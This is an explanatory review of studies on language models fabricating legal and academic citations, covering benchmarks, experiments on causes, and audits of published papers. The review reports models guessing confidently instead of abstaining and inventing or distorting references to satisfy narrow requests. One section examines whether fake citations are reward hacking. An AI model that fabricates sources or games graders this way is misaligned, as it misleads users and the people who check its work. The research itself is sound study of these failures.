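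These rates are much higher than the 6.57% in the drafting experiment because they include real cases that do not support the claim. Fan and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure only for questions about research papers, where GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a bad reference for 28.1% of its claims, and the source did not support 73.8%. The split for legal questions is unknown, but many of the failures may be real cases that do not support the claim. Search should mainly prevent invented cases, yet GPT-5.2's legal rate with search was 35.6%, no better than without it.

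The grading may also be less accurate in law, because many court opinions are harder to find in full on the open web than research papers. In the main comparison with human graders, the grading model agreed with them on 87.9% of judgements about support, but that comparison covered only research questions.

The rate tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, as the models built on their own earlier text. Someone who drafts a brief over a long chat may therefore see the same invented case several times, which could make it look more trustworthy.

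### The cases a court actually cited

When asked to draft a document, a model can cite whatever it remembers best. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked for particular cases instead. It turned each of 1,000 US opinions from the past decade into research questions and asked 21 models, without search, for the authorities the court had cited. Scores, from 0 to 100, combine the share of the model's citations that the court had also cited with the share of the court's citations that the model found.

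Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8, followed by OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini at 5.7. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.4 and GPT-5-mini 1.8. A real case that the court did not cite counts as a miss, so these scores do not mean that the models invented over 90% of their citations. A lawyer could often make the same argument with other cases. The scores do show that models rarely recall the specific authority that a dispute depended on.

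They also rarely abstained. Among answers with low scores, the share that nevertheless named a specific case was over 94% for 20 of the 21 models. GPT-5-mini had the lowest share, at 89.2%, which fits its caution in the tests of general references. (It is also possible that a limit of 400 tokens per answer cut some reasoning models short.)

Chen, Yin and Zhou then instructed three small downloadable models to state that they could not verify a citation if they were uncertain about it, rather than guess. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 37.3% of its answers, Qwen3-14B in 30.1% and Mistral 7B in only 1.7%. All three still gave almost no correct citations, so ideally they would have abstained nearly every time.

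### When the right authority is missing

The newest models appear only in a multiple-choice test. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note on what the cited case decided. CaseHOLD removes the note, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the candidates is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages by replacing the correct note with a similar one from another case.

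The table shows how often six models picked a note when none was right, and how often they chose "none" when the correct note was available. The last column comes from a side test on 406 passages, in which the models saw the case citation without the surrounding text.

| Model | Wrong pick when none was right | "None" when one was right | Right pick from the citation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 74.4% |
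| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 34.7% |

Choosing at random among six options would give a wrong pick 83% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed little ability to detect that the right answer was missing. GPT-6 Luna did somewhat better than GPT-4o-mini. It also recalled case law better, matching 53.0% of bare citations to the right note, against 34.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for chance. Both gains agree in direction with OpenAI's own tests, but GPT-6 Luna still chose a wrong authority two times out of three when the right one was missing.

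In a pilot with 1,000 passages, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna how confident it was in its picks, and its average stated confidence in the wrong ones was 91%. Jev, a newer type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked wrongly in only 30.1% of cases but also rejected 26.2% of the correct notes.

All the candidate notes in this test were real, so no model could invent a case. Demir measured how readily models commit to the nearest available authority, which is presumably also part of what happens when a model writes a citation from memory. The test also used each model's lowest reasoning setting, and most of the models were cheap. Neither Demir nor the other researchers in this section tested GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 on writing case citations from memory, so their tests don't show whether the large drop that Topaz and colleagues found between GPT-5.2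 and GPT-5.5 also occurs with case citations.

### How the database changes the rate

A measured fabrication rate also depends on how complete the checker's database is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, showed how large the effect can be. He had four commercial models answer 100 questions on Ukrainian law, then checked each statute they cited against a database of statutes that Ukrainian courts had cited. He did this for the same 400 answers with two versions of the database, one with about 467,000 citation records and one from ten weeks later with 331 million.

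With the small database, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be fabricated. With the large one, 0.1% to 1.1% did, and the models ranked in a different order. In both cases, the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

Ovcharov explains the gap with a simple model, which assumes that the small database holds a random share *p* of all the records. A statute that courts have cited *k* times is then in the database with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at about 0.15%, a statute with 1,000 citations has about a 78% chance of being included, and one with 100 citations about 14%. Less-cited statutes are more likely to be missing, and a model that cites a missing statute seems to be inventing law. This calculation, which uses no information about the models' accuracy, reproduced the small database's scores to within about two percentage points on average.

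To find out which database was right, Ovcharov checked the flagged citations against a separate register of legislation. The small database had flagged 54 citations from a fifth system, a chatbot that searches Ukrainian court decisions, and all 54 were real. The large database flagged four. Two were clearly fabricated, including one to Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. Another was real but missing from the database, and the fourth might be to a repealed article.

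Articles in a legal code are numbered consecutively, so a wrong number usually still belongs to a real article, and checking that the article exists can't detect the mistake. The low final rate therefore doesn't show that models rarely get statutes wrong. The Japanese checker, who also compared quotations with the text, found that 14.8% of statute mentions were false.

Databases of US case law have the same gaps. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them. Most of these used the numbering systems of Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Treating every missing case as fabricated would therefore give human lawyers a fabrication rate of about 10%, higher than GPT-5.1's 6.57%.

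The researchers who ran the drafting experiment warn that newer models cite lesser-known cases, which are more likely to be missing from free databases. A study that relied on CourtListener alone could therefore report a rise in fabrication when the models had only started citing less famous cases. Their own experiment should be largely free of this problem because they also used Westlaw.

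## Experiments on what makes models invent references

The tests so far compare finished models that differ in size, training data and post-training, so they can show that one model fabricates less than another, but not why. Some researchers have tried to isolate the causes by varying how well known a paper is, how much post-training a model has had, what the prompt asks for, or whether the model reasons first. Their results help explain how a model can become more accurate in general while its references stay unreliable.

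### Why guessing pays

In most tests of language models, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring encourages developers to build models that guess. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected scores are:

- giving an answer: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
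- "I don't know": 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A model with a 5% chance of writing a correct reference gains 0.05 points per attempt on average and loses no points for false references.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An error would lose one point at a target of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering; abstaining scores zero.

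| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

Current tests rarely include such a penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, and one might give partial credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, compares two small models on SimpleQA. By accuracy alone, o4-mini narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of the questions. Deducting one point for each error would reverse their ranking, with o4-mini scoring −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A model that declined every question would score 0.

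This argument about incentives doesn't show that benchmark scoring causes fabricated references. Benchmarks affect a model only as far as its developer trains towards them, and none of the ten requires a bibliography. Still, the argument fits the medical test by Topaz and colleagues, where nearly every model almost always gave a reference. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that developers can change this if they want to.

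### How often the training text mentions a paper

The scoring argument explains why models guess, but not why they so often don't know the answer. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), uses references to nonexistent articles as its example of hallucination. Its argument concerns base models and holds even if the training text contains no errors.

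A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can only memorise arbitrary facts such as a birthday or the page on which an article starts. Kalai and colleagues use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many a model will get wrong. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of them. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the number of things seen only once in a sample can be used to estimate how much remains unseen.

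The result assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true. A model can avoid all errors by answering only a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would no longer predict ordinary text well. According to Kalai and Vempala, post-training often similarly reduces hallucination while making the model less calibrated.

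Volume and page numbers are patternless facts, and so are most lists of co-authors. But Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate close to the share of facts seen once in training. A model therefore doesn't have to make mistakes about a paper that its training text mentions dozens of times. Real models still do, so their memory must be worse than the statistics require.

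In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often the training text mentions it. With search off, GPT-4.1 gave five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 records, 15 were correct, 68 described real papers but contained errors, and 17 were invented. Among 81 records of real papers, those for more highly cited papers matched the true records more closely (r = 0.75 on a logarithmic scale).

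In the extended version of this study, Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 starts to recall papers accurately once they have about 90 citations. It reproduced the records of papers with 1,248 or more citations almost word for word. These thresholds come from a small sample of one model in one field, but they suggest that a model can reproduce little of the literature from memory. The typical paper in the four fields that Naser audited has at most about 90 citations.

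Niimi also found that the most-cited half of the records was much more accurate than the other half. That comparison is partly circular, because an invented paper has no citations, and the published averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented records were in the less-cited half. The correlation among real papers doesn't have this problem, but it measures errors in real references, not fabrication.

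Publication years were an exception, because GPT-4.1 got them right no more often for famous papers than for obscure ones. Niimi suspects the model picks a plausible year for the topic instead of recalling the actual one. That would explain how the models Zhao and colleagues tested could put nearly every reference inside the requested date range. Fame can also cause errors when several well-known papers have similar titles. The article by Goodfellow and colleagues that GPT-4.1 garbled had 19,612 citations, and Niimi attributes the mistake to interference from papers with similar titles.

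Other results support the link between memory and fabrication. GPT-4o fabricated far fewer references on depression than on rarer disorders. In Naser's audit, all ten models had hallucination rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones. More training data or a larger model should help with both rarer topics and recent papers, but neither will help much with a paper that the training text hardly mentions.

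### From base model to assistant

Outsiders can't compare GPT-5.5 with its base model, because OpenAI doesn't offer one. Naboulsi (2026) used open models instead in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced, and a false citation satisfies anyone who doesn't check it.

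Naboulsi published the hypotheses and statistical methods before querying any model. The study covers twelve checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training, from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version trained to imitate good answers, a version further trained on people's preferences, and a final release. The final Tülu 3 releases also went through reinforcement learning.

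Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about a well-known work, 100 about an obscure one with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 about a work that doesn't exist. For the last group, a program searched four indexes and threw out any question whose invented title resembled a real one.

Every model answered every question with four prompts:

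- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing
- the question with a request for a long answer, without any mention of sources

The experiment produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in five indexes, and a language model with web search then checked any that remained unconfirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was, and an answer without citations counted as clean. The percentages below are therefore shares of answers, not of citations.

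On questions about obscure works, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Much of the increase is because base models rarely cite anything. In each row below, the first two figures are averages over the three model families, and the last is the odds of a fabricated citation relative to a base model.

| Stage | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer | Odds of fabrication, relative to base |
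|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 0.20 | 1 |
| After imitating good answers | 61% | 0.85 | 10.0 |
| After training on preferences | 80% | 1.36 | 17.1 |
| Final release | 80% | 1.37 | 17.0 |

(Odds ten times as high turn a 5% chance into about 35%, and odds 17 times as high turn it into about 47%.)

The base-model fabrication rate of 4.8% is not a sign of caution, because a model that gives no citation can't fabricate one. Naboulsi calls the rate a floor that results partly from the models' failure to cite. In OLMo 2, 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final release's.

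Most of the increase came with the first post-training stage, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Training on preferences added some more, and the last stage, reinforcement learning, added nothing measurable. This is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for fabricated references, at least in these models. But Tülu 3 presumably had much less reinforcement learning than a reasoning model like o3, so the result may not apply to such models.

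Naboulsi found that fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, and the small difference was not significant (p = 0.36 after correction for multiple tests). The main prediction had been a steeper rise for obscure works. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards answers that look sourced, fabrication should increase most where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Twelve checkpoints gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. With all fifteen, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known works. Post-training seems to have taught these models to cite in general, and false citations were a by-product.

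### What a request for citations does

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. In the nine post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three base models, the same request lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing. The gap was similar in law, science and medicine.

Most of the rise came from the request for citations rather than from longer answers having more room for them. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, only about 45% of answers from post-trained models contained fabricated citations.

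The evidence for the fall in the base models is weaker than for the rise in the others. One of the three added checkpoints was the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi has no explanation. Some developers may include material in the base stage that others save for post-training, but the study can't show this.

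Part of the rise in post-trained models occurs because an answer with more citations is more likely to contain a fabricated one. Across all twelve checkpoints, asking for citations hardly changed how many answers contained any, but it raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. After Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, post-trained and base models still differed in their response to the request, but by substantially less.

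Inviting the models to admit uncertainty, by contrast, made them cite much less often. With that prompt, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% for the question alone. This doesn't show whether the remaining citations were better.

### Obedience or reward hacking

Naboulsi's answer to whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". To test whether a careless grader would reward them, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether the cited works exist. The model chose the post-trained answer over the base model's answer in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it chose the post-trained one only 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. So a grader of this kind would reward the number of citations rather than how convincing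 they are.

Obedience to instructions could also explain the same data. Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models, and a model that obeys a request for sources it can't remember will invent them, regardless of what its graders preferred. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

Naboulsi also trained a small classifier to tell real citations from fabricated ones using the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. On new questions, it ranked a random fabricated citation as more suspicious than a random real one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance at this. The model's activations therefore contain some information about which citations are fabricated, though this doesn't mean that the model represents them as false.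 Developers might be able to use this signal to make models abstain.

The absolute percentages in this study are uncertain. Naboulsi hand-checked 150 citations and found that the pipeline missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones, and that about a fifth of those it marked as fabricated were real. The web-searching model couldn't search a case-law database, so it may have missed some false legal citations. It also became more likely to call citations fabricated partway through the work. A check found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the large differences between stages are probably real.

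Naboulsi tested no frontier models, and the largest of the fifteen checkpoints has 72 billion parameters, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether OpenAI or Anthropic has reduced fabrication. But it suggests that post-training, which these companies rely on to make models more honest, can also make them produce many more false citations.

### Reasoning under a rule the model cannot meet

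A prompt can also demand a particular kind of source. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, required GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to name ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in AI and machine learning, with search off. Researchers in these areas mostly publish at conferences, so there are few famous journal articles. The prompt required an entry in every field of each record and allowed no explanation, so the models could not easily abstain.

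Both models answered with reasoning on and with reasoning off, or at its minimum for Gemini. Twenty students searched Google Scholar for the 250 records from each setting. A distorted record is a reference with errors, in which the model presented a real conference paper or preprint as a journal article.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
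|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the journals-only rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distorted | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabricated | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real and accurate, journal or not | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

(One table in the paper gives 8.8% for GPT-5.2's fabrications without reasoning, but its own count of 20 in 250 makes 8.0%.)

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the rule and named conference papers that they remembered well. With reasoning, they followed the rule much more often, but they also more often altered the details of real papers or invented papers to fit it. For example, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini (Niimi doesn't say which) attributed a well-known NeurIPS conference paper on forecasting to a journal of the engineering society IEEE and made up a volume and page numbers. Of the 57 papers that the two models invented while reasoning,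 25 were supposed surveys or reviews, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

The evidence that reasoning increases fabrication is weaker than the evidence that it increases distortion. The rise in fabrication was statistically significant only for Gemini. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 invented seven more papers out of 250, which could be chance. It also gave more records that were fully accurate, so reasoning helped it more than it hurt overall.

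This fits the results on the legal questions in *HalluHard*, where reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's share of hallucinated claims. Reasoning may help a model choose sources it remembers when it can pick its own, but a model given an impossible request may use reasoning to make its answer look compliant. The risk of fabrication is greatest when a user asks for something narrow and insists on getting it. Lawyers often do this when they ask for a precedent from a particular court, and researchers do it when they ask for only recent journal articles.

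### More references in every solution

In the studies above, researchers ask for references or set rules for them. Models can also cite sources without being asked, and in one setting newer models do so far more than older ones. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems for training models. An appendix compares four older open models with their newer counterparts on 90 of the problems each, without internet access.

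One model extracted everything in the solutions that looked like a reference, and an AI agent then searched the web for each. Of 19,864 mentions, the agent judged 3,492 (17.6%) to be fake. More than half of the 720 solutions contained at least one of these.

| Older model → newer model | Mentions per solution | Fakes per solution | Share of mentions that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
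| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

Overall, the newer models made 5.6 times as many mentions per solution and 5.0 times as many fake ones. The share of mentions that were fake therefore fell slightly, from about 19% to about 17%, and it rose in only two of the four pairs. A developer who reported only that share could fairly claim a small improvement.

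Son and colleagues suspect that training with search tools is responsible. Developers now often reward models for supporting their claims with sources found online, so a model may learn to cite routinely. When search is off, it might keep citing and invent references it would normally have looked up. But Son and colleagues did not isolate the effect of search training, and the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, data and training methods.

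The counts could also be inflated. If the newer models write longer solutions, they will mention more sources for that reason alone. The solutions presumably include the chain of thought, so a user who reads only the final answer may see fewer fake references. Some of the 3,492 may be obscure but real papers, since the agent counted a reference as fake when it couldn't find it.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Son and colleagues gave 500 problems to a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, with and without an instruction to attempt the actual problem and state which steps remained unresolved. The instruction cut the share of answers with apparently fabricated citations from 38% to 7%. It also eliminated answers that only called the problem open or surveyed known results, which had accounted for 22% of the total. The model had probably given many of the false citations in place of an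 argument it could not produce.

### Why one test found no unrequested citations

Naser's audit seems to contradict this. As a control, Naser gave the ten models the same topics without asking for citations, and their 3,030 answers contained none. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabricated references and that models have no built-in tendency to produce them.

Both results can be right because the two studies counted different things. To avoid false alarms in the control, Naser's program recognised a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and either a DOI or volume and page numbers. One of the fakes that Son and colleagues list is "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic". It has an author and a title but none of those features, so Naser's program would have missed it.

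The tasks also differ. An overview of a topic in structural engineering can be written without sources, but mathematicians routinely cite other people's theorems to support steps in a proof. Son and colleagues found citation phrases in 66.9% of solutions to their research problems but in only 10.0% of solutions to problems from AIME, a competition for school students. The difference in models seems less important, since both studies include DeepSeek and Kimi models, though not the same versions.

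Naboulsi's models often cited works even when the prompt asked only for a long answer, but many of the questions were about finding a particular work, so a question can call for citations without mentioning them. Conversely, any hint in a control prompt that references are unwelcome would reduce the number of citations.

Naser's conclusion is probably true of ordinary explanatory answers but too broad for specialised work. Unlike most everyday questions to a chatbot, a legal brief, grant application or literature review calls for references whether or not the user asks for them.

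## Fabricated references in published papers and reports

Several teams have used programs to look up thousands or millions of references in published papers and find out how many are fabricated. The audits that compare years show a steep rise by 2025, but their estimates of how common fabricated references are can differ by a factor of twenty.

### How an audit works

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested requests for recent papers.) The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

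The procedure had five steps:

1. A program extracted the references from each paper's source file, PDF or database record. It dropped the 18.2% that had no title.
2. It looked up each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and accepted small differences, such as up to three changed characters. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. GPT-4o-mini removed references to news articles and other non-academic documents, and reread titles that the program had extracted badly. That left 1.54% unmatched.
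4. The program searched for the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if the paper turned up or if the same title appeared in at least three records. One record wouldn't be enough, because Google Scholar can list an invented paper once someone has cited it.
5. The researchers subtracted the unmatched rate from before chatbots.

The last step is needed because typing errors, unindexed works and extraction failures left some references unmatched long before ChatGPT. The researchers took November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the baseline. In their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they estimate the number of fabricated references in month *t* as

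*N*ₜ = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ

where *R*ₜ is the number of references in that month's papers. The term *ε*ₜ is the increase since November 2022 in the chance that a reference is unmatched, adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite. For arXiv in August 2025, *ε* was 0.39% and *N* was 3,353, which implies about 860,000 references that month.

This gives a total but doesn't identify which references are fabricated. The total would be too high if authors had started citing more works that the indexes miss, and too low if many invented references have titles close to real ones. Zhao and colleagues chose lenient matching rules and think their estimate is probably too low.

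An audit without a baseline needs a very reliable program or a lot of checking by hand. İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an earlier version of the paper, which reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. None of the 939 references behind that figure turned out to be fabricated. The program had misread identifiers and extracted no references from 16 of the surveys. A second audit, based on the surveys' source files, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

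Tools that check references still wrongly flag many real ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) gave five of these tools 104 references, 71 of them real. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones.

### Preprints and biomedical articles

Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four archives.

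| Archive | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for the whole of 2025. The data ended in August, so the figures for the months after that come from a fitted growth curve.

The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that this may reflect newer tools that search the web and collect citations automatically, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the false references came from systems that could search the web.

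### Whose papers contain them, and who gets the credit

Most of the affected papers contain only a few false references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors using some of a model's suggestions without checking them all than with mass production of fake papers.

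Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none. Last authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% less before 2023 than those on the comparison papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing much more than before and had largely caught up.

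The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.44). This correlation supports the link to language models, though fields differ in other ways too.

Invented references also skew scientific credit toward researchers who are already prominent. The real researchers named in them had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. One would expect this if models reproduce most readily the names that appear most often in their training text.

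### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz's team, which also ran the 26-model test of medical references, published an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026 of about 2.5 million open-access articles that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report by the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, the team's program used a reference's identifier to retrieve the matching record and compared that record with the printed reference. If the two differed, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a title found in none of them as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong identifier as an error.

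Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in early 2026, up to mid-February, when the audit ended. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Review articles, which doctors use to keep up with research, had a rate 57% higher than other articles.

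About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In the worst example, a paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references did not exist, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists. The team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts. The same two authors were on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Some of the increase may therefore be due to growth in fraud.

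Topaz and colleagues suggested that a publication delay of 100 to 200 days explains why the rise began in mid-2024. That can't be the whole explanation, because papers appear on arXiv within days and the steepest rise there began at about the same time.

The program's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references may have been real. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical-review organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the published account lacks considerable detail about the methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed, as Practical Neurology notes.

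### Conference papers and a sample across all fields

For the *GhostCite* audit, Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their program flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed that 739 were invalid. One NeurIPS 2025 paper, for example, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which appears in no index.

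The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier rates were therefore already about half of the 2025 rate or more. Copying is one older source of error. For example, sixteen papers cite a well-known image-recognition paper under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the citation button on a conference website.

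Fabricated references increased more sharply at language processing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with a fabricated reference at three such conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the last one, EMNLP 2025. The share of such papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026).

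*Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI also ran an audit covering all subjects. They sampled over 4,000 articles, book chapters and conference papers that five large publishers released in 2025, and Grounded AI's program ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had real references, and 13 were unclear.

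If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. That estimate is probably too low, because nobody checked the few hundred other publications that the program flagged as risky. It could still overstate the number with AI fabrications, because the team did not subtract the invalid references that people were already producing before chatbots.

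The newest audits, from the second half of 2026, found that the problem grew. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which audited computing education research, found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE TS conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimated that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two probably fabricated references.

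### Why the levels differ

| Audit | What counts | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Titles not found, above the 2022 level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Lancet audit | Titles not found, among references with an identifier | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | Titles not found, confirmed by hand | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Works not found, in the 100 most suspicious publications | 1.6% of publications, 2025 |
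| Russinovich and colleagues | Works not found, or substantially wrong authors | About 5% of NeurIPS papers with at least two, 2025 |

Two audits of PubMed Central produced very different results. In the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Each paper had about 39 references that the team could check, so roughly 0.013% of those references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate, 0.27%, is about twenty times as high.

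The choice of references probably explains much of the gap. The Lancet team checked only references with a usable identifier, which left out more than a fifth of the 125.6 million in its papers. Fabricated references are probably much more common among those left out, since many invented references have no identifier, including over half of those in Seifi and Seyfi's test. Zhao and colleagues' method may explain the rest of the gap, because it counts any unexplained rise in unmatched titles as fabrication.

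*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted. Russinovich and colleagues report about 5% for the same conference, although they count only papers with two or more fabricated references. They treat a reference as fabricated if its title is real but its authors are substantially wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues accept such references as valid. Models get co-authors wrong much more often than titles, so this rule alone could raise the rate substantially.

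Each audit applies the same rule to every year, so these differences affect the trends much less than the levels. The rise also appears both in audits that confirmed every case by hand and in the one that subtracted a baseline. The rise is therefore well established, but the true level remains uncertain.

### Rising counts and improving models

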